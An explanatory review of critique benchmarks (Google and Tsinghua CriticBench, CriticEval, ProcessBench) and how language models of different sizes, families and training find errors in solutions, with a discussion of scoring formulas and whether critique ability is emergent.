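# How well language models of different sizes and families find errors: results from critique benchmarks

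## What a critique benchmark asks and how it is scored

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model finds mistakes in answers to problems. Its makers collect problems, mostly in mathematics, programming and science, and answers written by language models. Before the test, they determine which answers are wrong. The model being tested, called the critic, reads a problem and an answer and judges the answer without seeing the official solution. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, and is sometimes the same model as the critic.

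Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, give a typical item. Heather buys two packs of razors. A pack holds four razors and costs $4, the shop has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and Heather also has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost? The generator, Google's PaLM 2, reasoned in three steps:

1. Two packs of four make 8 razors.
2. Two packs at $4 each, less the $2 coupon, come to $6.
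3. $6 divided by 8 is $0.75, so the answer is 75.

Step 2 forgets the free pack. Heather pays $4 less $2, and each razor costs 25 cents.

A benchmark can ask a critic for four things about the razor solution. The least demanding is a verdict that the answer is incorrect. The critic may also have to name the first wrong step, explain the error (the second pack was free), or give the correct answer (25). In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the critic returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends this format from mathematics to the natural sciences, computer science and logic. The task stops at the first error because later steps can be hard to judge. Step 3 of the razor solution correctly divides six by eight to get 0.75, but it uses a false number, so people can disagree about whether the step is wrong.

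Benchmarks combine these tasks differently. Luo and colleagues have the critic write an analysis but score only the verdict because, they argue, good reasoning and correct conclusions tend to go together. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requires a verdict, the faulty step and the reason it is wrong, but checks the reason only when the verdict and step are correct. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) has the model critique an answer and then correct it.

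A citation of "CriticBench" can mean any of three data sets. Luo and colleagues, most of them at Google, built one, and Lin and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, built another, unrelated one. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also used the name when it was first posted in February 2024, but had dropped it by the revision of that October. The labels "Google CriticBench" and "Tsinghua CriticBench" distinguish the two that still share the name.

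Much of the interest in these tests comes from an AI safety problem called scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines as how to reliably supervise AI systems that may be more capable than whoever checks them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people struggle to supervise an agent that acts faster than they can review its work, or that works outside their expertise. An AI critic could help by pointing out mistakes the person would have missed. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

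### The models that take the test

Critics differ in size and in training. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts; "7B" in a model's name means seven billion parameters. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. For example, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion in *Variation in Verification*. Comparisons within a family come closest to isolating the effect of size, because training data and methods also differ between families.

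A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Base models follow instructions poorly, so Lin and colleagues tested them only with few-shot prompts, which include a few worked examples. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with good responses, and often also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses. A reasoning model is trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini are examples.

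Any of these models can act as a critic if given a suitable prompt. Developers can also fine-tune a model on written critiques. Auto-J and UltraCM, which each have 13 billion parameters, were trained this way. A process reward model instead gives each step of a solution a score or a right-or-wrong label, usually with no explanation. For models that produce scores, Zheng and colleagues treat the first step that scores below a threshold as the first error. They use the threshold that works best on the easiest part of their benchmark.

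### Where the labels and the errors come from

A critic's score can be no more reliable than the labels used to compute it. The easiest labels to produce come from an answer key. Luo and colleagues compare the generator's final number with the known one, and for code they run unit tests, short checks that a program returns the expected output. Neither method needs a human reader, so they could start from a pool of 780,000 answers.

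Both methods look only at the end result, but a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Zhou and colleagues count a response as correct if its final answer matches the key, so a critic loses credit for rightly objecting to such a solution. This problem is small for grade-school questions but serious for olympiad-level ones. When Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions whose final answers were correct, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, a grade-school set, and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set.

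Human experts avoid this, but labelling takes them a long time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert labour to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. For ProcessBench, three experts read each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree, and they concede that this may have removed some of the hardest cases. Their annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so they received reference solutions to check against. People overseeing AI models face the same difficulty when they check work they could not do themselves.

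Even experts need a rule for labeling the steps that follow a mistake. Pandit and colleagues mark every step that builds on an earlier error as wrong, so they would mark step 3 of the razor solution wrong as well as step 2.

The errors in a benchmark are either natural, meaning that a generator made them on its own, or inserted into a correct solution. To collect natural errors, Zeng and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer with some randomness, aiming for about half the answers to be wrong. Luo and colleagues wanted persuasive mistakes, so where they could, they kept the wrong answer that the generator gave most often. In *MPBench* (2025), GPT-4o inserted the errors. The location of an inserted error is known from the start, but Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not look like the ones models make naturally, and a critic could do well by spotting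 the edit. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses both kinds, with human-annotated benchmarks to measure detection and purpose-built sets of faulty solutions for experiments on self-correction.

### The scoring formulas

Two rates describe how a critic behaves. The error detection rate, D, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate, A, is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Several papers call D the true negative rate and A the true positive rate, because they treat "correct" as the positive class. A third quantity, precision or P, is the share of the critic's rejections that fall on answers that really are wrong. Benchmarks then boil the verdicts down to a single number, commonly with one of these formulas:

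- Accuracy = (wrong answers rejected + correct answers accepted) / all answers
- Error-class F1 = 2 × P × D / (P + D)
- Balanced accuracy = (D + A) / 2
- Balanced F1 = 2 × D × A / (D + A)

A critic that flags all 100 answers in a set as wrong, when only 50 are, has an accuracy of 50%. It catches every wrong answer, so D is 100%, and half of its flags are correct, so P is 50%. Its error-class F1 is therefore 66.7. It accepts none of the correct answers, so A is 0 and its balanced F1 is also 0.

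A second, lenient critic rejects 20% of the wrong answers and accepts 95% of the correct ones. It therefore rejects 10 wrong answers and accepts 47.5 correct ones, averaged over repeated runs, for an accuracy of 57.5%. Of its 12.5 rejections, 10 are of wrong answers, so P is 80%. Error-class F1 is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 32.0, and balanced F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 + 0.95), or 33.0. The first critic, which does not check the answers, has about twice the error-class F1 of this one.

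The mix of answers matters too. Here are the same two critics, behaving exactly as before, on sets with different shares of wrong answers:

| Critic | Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy | Error-class F1 | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20% | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 50% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 80% | 80.0 | 88.9 | 50.0 | 0 |
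| Lenient | 20% | 80.0 | 28.6 | 57.5 | 33.0 |
| Lenient | 50% | 57.5 | 32.0 | 57.5 | 33.0 |
| Lenient | 80% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 57.5 | 33.0 |

Real critics can be this lopsided. In Zeng and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B, prompted without examples, rejects 98.3% of wrong solutions but accepts only 3.2% of correct ones. Claude 3 Haiku, prompted with three examples, accepts 99.0% of correct solutions but rejects only 8.1% of wrong ones. These rates give an error-class F1 of about 69 for Llama and 15 for Haiku. Balanced F1 reverses the order, with about 6 for Llama and 15 for Haiku. Neither model is much use as a critic, and only balanced F1 gives both a low score.

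Tsinghua CriticBench scores models by their F1 at identifying wrong answers, which make up 51.63% of its set. Lin and colleagues compare models with random guessing, which scores 50.8, but flagging every answer as wrong would score about 68.1. Only GPT-4 scored higher than that among the models they tested with few-shot prompts. Beating the random baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model can find errors.

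Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against both accuracy and ordinary F1 for a similar reason, and recommend balanced accuracy. They consider critics used to compare generators. If a generator's true error rate is x, the critic rejects a share D × x + (1 − A) × (1 − x) of its answers. The measured gap between two generators is therefore the true gap multiplied by D + A − 1, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale. This factor is 0.15 for the lenient critic, so generators that err 30% and 50% of the time would appear to err 9.5% and 12.5% of the time. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting the critic with the highest balanced accuracy found the best critic 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

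Collot and colleagues did not include balanced F1 in that comparison, but it has one clear advantage for measuring how well a critic finds errors. It falls towards the lower of the two rates, whereas balanced accuracy gives 50 to a critic that cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. On the first-error task of Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B has a balanced accuracy of 49.4 and a balanced F1 of 2.5, which together imply that it passes nearly every correct solution and locates almost no errors.

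### Why scores from different benchmarks do not line up

Scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly, even when they have the same label. For example, "F1" means balanced F1 in ProcessBench but error-class F1 in Tsinghua CriticBench. Pandit and colleagues use the name "balanced F1" to avoid this confusion.

Scores also depend on the task. When the task is to locate the first error, a critic gets credit for a wrong solution only if it names the right step. Its accuracy on wrong solutions is therefore a stricter measure than a plain error detection rate, and guessing scores far below 50. Pandit and colleagues ran several tasks on the same 200 solutions. GPT-5 scored a balanced F1 of 89.5 on judging whether each solution was correct and 69.7 on locating the first error. The smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3 and 45.3. The wording of the prompt matters even within one task. Gemini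 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when asked directly for the first wrong step, and 62.8 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first error from its labels.

With task and formula both held fixed, the problems and the generators still differ. Llama-3.3-70B, with its 2.5 on Hard2Verify, scores 58.0 on ProcessBench.

Other benchmarks use different scales. Zeng and colleagues combine scores for the verdict, error step and error reason into an "MR-Score", using weights they chose to widen the gaps between models. *CriticEval* reports how closely a critic's ratings match human ratings. It also uses GPT-4 to score the written critiques from 1 to 10, with the human-checked reference critique fixed at 8. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in the questions and images they receive, reports error detection as a percentage, two quality scores from 0 to 2, and a composite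 score out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 40.2%, 1.66, 1.86 and 35.4 respectively.

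## Early evidence that only large models can critique

In March 2023 the AI researcher Eric Jang asked three chatbots to write a poem that does not rhyme. All three poems rhymed. Jang then asked each model whether its poem met the assignment. OpenAI's GPT-4 apologised for the rhymes and wrote a second poem that mostly avoided them. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude both replied that their poems did not rhyme. GPT-4 also correctly replied that its answer to a reworded river-crossing puzzle was wrong, but its next attempt failed too. Jang suggested that this ability to check one's own work appears only at some scale of model size and data quality. He called his examples anecdotal and said OpenAI might instead have used an undisclosed training method.

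Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). According to the paper, such an ability cannot be predicted from the results of small models. The paper also notes that better training data can make an ability appear in smaller models, so the number of parameters at which it emerges is not necessarily fixed.

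### Google CriticBench

Luo and colleagues tested Jang's conjecture in October 2023. They argued that the question had to be answered before models were used as critics, because a critic that does no better than guessing cannot improve the work it reviews.

Their questions came from three existing sets: GSM8K for grade-school mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and TruthfulQA for questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. PaLM 2 models of five sizes answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for programming, producing the pool of 780,000 answers. Luo and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each question and model, about 15,000 in all. They then filtered these down to 3,234 answers, exactly half of them incorrect.

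Luo and colleagues designed the filters to make the test harder. Besides preferring the most common wrong answer, they favoured solutions with more reasoning steps, which are more convincing when wrong. For code, they chose faulty programs that passed as many unit tests as possible. They also dropped the two smallest generators' answers, which were very low quality.

The last filter selected problems of medium difficulty. For each question, Luo and colleagues divided the number of times a generator gave the right answer by the number of times it gave its most common wrong answer. A ratio near 1 means the generator gave the two answers about equally often. The researchers kept mathematics questions with ratios from about 0.35 to 1.41. A question with 30 right answers and 25 identical wrong ones would pass the filter, but one with 60 and 2 would not.

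Each critic saw a few worked examples, wrote an analysis of the answer and then gave a verdict. Luo and colleagues averaged each critic's accuracy over eight runs. On the mathematics and factual questions, medium-sized and smaller PaLM 2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models scored close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Only PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM 2 model, did clearly better, and it scored only 54.14% on code. They concluded that the results support Jang's claim.

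This evidence is weaker than it looks. Google never published PaLM 2's parameter counts, so nobody can say at what parameter count the improvement came. The models compared were also all base models, with no instruction tuning. Luo and colleagues ran ChatGPT only for reference, because it was instruction-tuned and OpenAI had not disclosed its size. The experiment therefore shows how base models behave with a few examples in the prompt, but most people who use a model as a critic use an instruction-tuned one.

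Luo and colleagues also removed the obvious errors that a small critic would be most likely to catch, because they wanted items that separate strong models from weak ones. When they skipped the difficulty filter, critics judged answers more accurately on questions that the models answered with more certainty. A small model that scores 50% on the filtered set might do better on an ordinary mix of mistakes.

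Jang's examples were cases of self-critique, in which a model judges its own answers. Larger PaLM 2 models were better at this only for mathematics answers, and accuracy on answers to factual questions stayed near chance at every size. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model answers a factual question wrongly because it has learned a misconception, which it still has when it checks the answer. A mistake in reasoning or arithmetic is easier to notice on a second look.

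Luo and colleagues also tested whether self-critique improves accuracy. They had models answer each GSM8K question 64 times and took a majority vote, first over all the answers and then over only those the model had not judged wrong. Filtering the answers raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2, from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4, and from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT. These gains are small, and in 2024 the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. More recently, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported significant gains on planning benchmarks from having models critique their own answers.

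### Tsinghua CriticBench and the 13-billion threshold

In February 2024 Lin and colleagues quantified the threshold with a benchmark of 3,825 items from 15 data sets, covering mathematics, common sense, code, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates) and algorithmic tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). Eight models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families wrote the answers. The researchers labelled the answers by automatic matching, had GPT-4 check the labels, and settled disagreements by hand. They did not select for convincing errors, so the answers are closer to what these models ordinarily produce.

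They tested 17 models as critics, two of them specially trained for critique. The general models received up to three kinds of prompt: one that asks only for a verdict, one that asks for an analysis as well, and one that includes worked examples. Lin and colleagues concluded that models with more than 13 billion parameters have some ability to critique, meaning that they beat the score of random guessing. Here are the error-class F1 scores behind that claim, with random guessing at 50.80:

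| Critic | Verdict only | With analysis | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | – | – | 41.33 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | – | – | 32.47 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | – | – | 52.48 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 60.47 | 46.81 | 42.31 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 58.41 | 42.87 | 47.79 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.45 | 11.80 | 40.56 |
| Vicuna-13B | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 |
| Vicuna-33B | 23.96 | 45.64 | 51.83 |
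| Mistral-7B | – | – | 55.70 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | – | – | 63.98 |
| Mixtral-8×7B-instruct | 33.36 | 43.34 | 53.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |

When models are given worked examples, their scores almost fit the claim that only large models can critique. Every open model with more than 13 billion parameters scores above 50.80, and Mistral-7B is the only smaller one that does. It is a serious exception, because its 55.70 also beats Vicuna-33B and the base version of LLaMA-2-70B, which exceed 50.80 by only 1.03 and 1.68 points. Scores also don't always rise with size among the smaller models. LLaMA-2-13B scores 32.47, well below LLaMA-2-7B at 41.33.

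Without worked examples, there is no size threshold. When the prompt asks only for a verdict, LLaMA-2-7B-chat beats random guessing by almost ten points, while the larger Vicuna-33B and Mixtral-8×7B-instruct fall far below it. The same model can score above or below random guessing depending on the prompt.

The threshold is also too low. A critic that flagged every answer as wrong would score 68.1, higher than the 67.64 of LLaMA-2-70B-chat, the best open general model in the table. Only GPT-4 and, with the verdict-only prompt, GPT-3.5 score above 68.1.

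A model can score below random guessing and still have some skill. Lin and colleagues report that Vicuna-13B flagged 22.04% of answers when asked only for a verdict and 4.8% when also asked for an analysis. Error-class F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of all flags and all wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, about 516 are wrong, and the verdict-only prompt yields about 220 flags. An F1 of 40.99 therefore requires about 151 correct flags, or 69% of the flags. With the analysis prompt, an F1 of 11.84 requires about 33 correct flags out of 48, or roughly 70%. Random flags would be correct 52% of the time, so Vicuna-13B picked out wrong answers better than chance with either prompt. Its F1 was low because it flagged few answers, and it flagged even fewer when asked for an analysis.

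Much of the apparent effect of size may come from how readily models flag errors. On the algorithmic tasks with worked examples, LLaMA-2-13B scores 5.83 and LLaMA-2-7B scores 30.97. A coin flip would score 40.51, so the larger model probably accepted nearly every answer as correct. This would make it a poor critic, but for a reason that has little to do with its ability to understand the problems.

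Training affected some scores more than size did. With worked examples in the prompt, the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B scores 15 points higher than the base version, while the 70B base model scores only 11 points higher than the 7B one. The chat versions also improve steadily with size with this prompt, unlike the base versions. But instruction tuning does not always help, and it lowers Mixtral-8×7B's score by ten points. These differences are a further reason not to generalise from the base models in Google CriticBench.

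### CriticEval's two measures

The third early benchmark, *CriticEval*, covers a wider range of work. Its nine tasks include translation, summarising, general chat and harmlessness as well as mathematics and code. Models must judge single answers, compare pairs of answers, write corrected answers, and judge other models' critiques. The answers range from low quality to fully correct. GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, and human experts reviewed and revised them. Lan and colleagues evaluated 35 models, including instruction-tuned families in several sizes.

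For judgments of single answers, the table below shows the scores GPT-4 gave each critic's written feedback and the critic's agreement with human ratings, measured as a rank correlation multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means the critic ranks the answers in the same order as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Family | Size | Written feedback (1–10) | Correlation with human ratings |
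|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Chat | 7B | 4.05 | −8.09 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Chat | 14B | 4.81 | 14.32 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Chat | 72B | 5.57 | 42.64 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 7B | 3.44 | 20.81 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 13B | 3.70 | 30.61 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | 4.12 | 32.79 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 5.20 | 49.09 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 6.03 | 58.61 |
| Mistral | 7B | 4.70 | 43.66 |
| Mixtral | 8×7B | 5.31 | 51.00 |

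Within every family, the larger model does better on both measures, which is the most consistent evidence in the three benchmarks that size helps. But only Qwen's results look like emergence, with no significant correlation at 7 or 14 billion parameters and a solid one at 72 billion. The other families already show a correlation at 7 billion.

Size predicts critique ability poorly across model families. InternLM2-7B scores 49.09 on agreement with human raters, higher than Qwen-72B, which is about ten times larger and writes somewhat better feedback. InternLM2-7B also beats Llama-2-70B on both agreement and feedback quality. If there is a minimum size for critique, it differs between families.

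### Whether the metric creates the jump

Emergence was already in dispute by the time these benchmarks appeared. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability can come from how researchers score a model. Suppose a model must produce L tokens (the units of text it writes one at a time) and gets each one right with probability p. If any error means a score of zero, its chance of success is about p to the power L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 3% to 33% to 77%, so gradual improvement on each token looks like an ability appearing from almost nothing.

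Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored on exact answers, but the improvement became smooth when the same outputs were rescored by how many tokens were wrong. Adding more test questions had a similar effect, because a success rate of 1% can look like zero on a small test. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and whether the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question is correct.

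A critic's verdict is a choice between two options, "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose the probability it gives to "incorrect" on a typical wrong answer rises with model size from 30% to 45% to 60%. A critic that always returns its most likely verdict would accept the answer at the first two sizes and reject it at the third. Tsinghua CriticBench ran its models without randomness, which produces this kind of cut-off. Google CriticBench sampled with some randomness and averaged eight runs, so gradual gains were more likely to show. Both benchmarks score only the final verdicts, so their scores don't show whether the smaller models' probabilities were already improving.

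*CriticEval* uses an all-or-nothing metric for comparisons. A critic sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better one both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a critic that always prefers the first answer would score zero. Qwen-7B scores 5.33, Qwen-14B 15.78 and Qwen-72B 44.00. The two smaller models score below chance, which suggests that the order of the answers often swayed them. GPT-4's ratings of the models' written comparisons rise more gradually, from 3.47 to 3.98 to 5.02.

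In the Qwen results on single answers, written quality rises by exactly 0.76 at each step. The rank correlation, which is not an all-or-nothing metric, also rises gradually, though it appears to start from nothing. It gains 22 points when the model doubles from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and another 28 when the model grows about fivefold to 72 billion. The correlation becomes statistically significant only at 72 billion, but significance is a yes-or-no cut-off that depends on the number of answers in the test. In a single sample, a correlation of 14.32 would become significant with about 190 answers. These results support Schaeffer and colleagues on the importance of test size more than on the choice of metric.

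The smooth rise in written quality does not prove that the smallest Qwen could critique. A scale from 1 to 10 has no chance level, so it is unclear what score a fluent but useless critique would get. Qwen-7B scored 4.05 for its written feedback even though its ratings had no detectable relationship to human ratings. Feedback and ratings are also different parts of a critic's output, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues rescored identical outputs.

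*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence should hold when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes. The 13-billion-parameter threshold does not hold across prompts in Lin and colleagues' own results. Emergence on Google CriticBench may not hold across sets of questions, because the benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. If its questions are all about equally hard, models tend to start passing many of them at about the same size, so the average score rises more steeply than it would on a broader set.

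Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct experimental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and grade-school mathematics in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

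Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. These metrics included the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75, which a model can get by giving each of four options the same probability. The early improvement therefore did not mean that the models had begun to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

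*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) rejects the focus on metrics. It holds that emergence means the arrival of a new capability, which a metric may or may not register. On this view, researchers can settle a case only by examining what has changed inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, finds that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

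Du and colleagues' account would explain why size predicts critique so poorly across families. If an ability depends on loss, a small model can acquire it through more or better training data. They point to LLaMA-13B, which outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one of the exam sets. The strong results of Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B as critics fit this pattern. But Du and colleagues did not test critique, and they warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their emergent abilities, so loss may not be a sufficient predictor either.

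## Locating the first error in mathematics: size against reasoning training

According to *FaithSieve* (2026), BIG-Bench Mistake was the first benchmark to make locating the first error an explicit task. The main benchmark of this kind for mathematics is ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024.

### How ProcessBench works

Zheng and colleagues used four public datasets, taking grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems up to olympiad level from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Some models started a new paragraph at almost every line, while others put several deductions in one. To make the paragraphs more consistent, the researchers removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete step. They dropped any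 solution whose final answer changed during this reformatting.

The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one. Three to five experts labelled each solution, counting wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications as errors. They found faulty steps in many solutions with the right final answer, so 2,221 solutions are labelled as flawed and 1,179 as correct.

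The experts often disagreed at first, even on the roughly 70% of solutions that the researchers kept. The first three experts all agreed on 80.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are probably still wrong, so a perfect critic might not score 100.

One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model reasoned as follows, with steps numbered from 0:

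- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The correct label is 2. The formula in step 2 has the wrong sign, since cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given the right answer, 152. Step 3, like the last step of the razor solution, is sound but builds on a mistake, so the benchmark does not label it.

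QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, solved this item. It checked the solution paragraph by paragraph and tested the formula in step 2 on an angle of 30°. The cosine of 30° is about 0.87 and the cosine of 150° is about −0.87, so the formula fails, and the model gave step 2 as the first error.

### Size ladders from 2024

Zheng and colleagues prompted 19 general models to act as critics. The table shows the three families with the clearest progression of sizes, followed by GPT-4o and two reasoning models. The first two columns average each model's rates over the four parts of the benchmark, and the last column gives the published average of the four balanced F1 scores.

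| Critic | Flawed solutions with the right step named (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.4 | 74.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.2 | 84.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.9 | 95.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.1 | 93.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.5 | 98.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.0 | 94.3 | 37.8 |
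| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 41.0 | 91.1 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 69.2 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 81.9 | 95.1 | 87.9 |

In each family the largest model beats the smallest by a wide margin. Llama-3.1's score rises from 5.1 at 8 billion parameters to 52.7 at 70 billion, mostly because the larger model is better at leaving correct solutions alone. It is hardly better at finding errors, so the jump is weaker evidence of emergence than it looks. On the MATH problems the larger model is worse, naming the right step in 35.4% of flawed solutions against 41.9% for the smaller one. The smaller model reports an error in nearly every solution, and because errors in ProcessBench cluster in the early steps, a model that always flags an early step will often name the right one.

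The smallest model in Qwen2.5-Coder, a family specialised for programming, instead accepts almost every solution, and the larger Coder models improve by finding more errors. The smallest models in the two families therefore get similar, very low scores for opposite reasons.

The scoring procedure also exaggerates the Llama jump. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts. Voting makes a critic do what it usually does almost every time, much as a cut-off can make a smooth improvement look sudden. When each Llama critic answered once, always choosing its most likely next word, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 14.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model 44.2, a gap of 30 points, compared with 48 under voting.

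Larger Qwen2.5 models don't always score higher. The 32-billion-parameter model scores below the 14-billion one because it locates fewer errors, although it accepts more of the correct solutions. The 72-billion model is the best of the four at finding errors, but it fails to locate the first error in more than half of the flawed solutions.

### The effect of reasoning training

QwQ-32B-Preview correctly identifies the first wrong step about twice as often as Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer, but it also rejects many more correct solutions. Its balanced F1 is 22 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's and 10 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size. OpenAI's o1-mini, whose size is undisclosed, is far better than QwQ-32B-Preview at both locating errors and accepting correct solutions.

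Reasoning training helps most on the hardest problems. o1-mini leads Qwen2.5-72B by 93.2 to 76.2 on GSM8K and by 82.4 to 52.2 on Omni-MATH.

QwQ's score of 71.5 came from the vote over eight attempts. In a single run without randomness it averaged 49.1, compared with 58.5 for Qwen2.5-72B under the same conditions. Reasoning models often fall into repetitive loops when run without randomness. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports this problem for its own models. Looping would explain why QwQ got worse both at naming errors and at accepting correct solutions, because a model stuck in a loop never reaches an answer. The o1-mini score is from a single attempt, so voting can't account for it.

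All of these are 2024 scores and are now mainly of historical interest. In March 2026 *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reported ProcessBench scores for four newer reasoning models. Three of them are existing Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1. They can be set beside ordinary models of the same size and lineage:

| Size and lineage | Ordinary model | Trained on R1's reasoning |
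|---|---|---|
| 8B, Llama | 5.1 | 41.2 |
| 14B, Qwen | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| 32B, Qwen | 49.3 | 77.3 |

The ordinary models had the benefit of voting and the reasoning models did not, but voting lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 14.1 in a single run. Reasoning training still adds 27 points to that higher score, and it adds 21 points at 14 billion parameters and 28 at 32 billion. Going from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-72B, which is five times larger, adds 9 points.

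The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters and scored 80.3, higher than every critic in the 2024 table except o1-mini. On the two olympiad-level parts it scored 77.0, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 53.4.

Reasoning training probably doesn't account for all of that. Qwen3 is also a newer generation, with different training data throughout. ProcessBench draws on public problems that have been online for years, and a model that has memorized the answer to a problem can reject a wrong solution without following its argument, though it would still have to find the faulty step.

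### Hard2Verify: errors in frontier models' proofs

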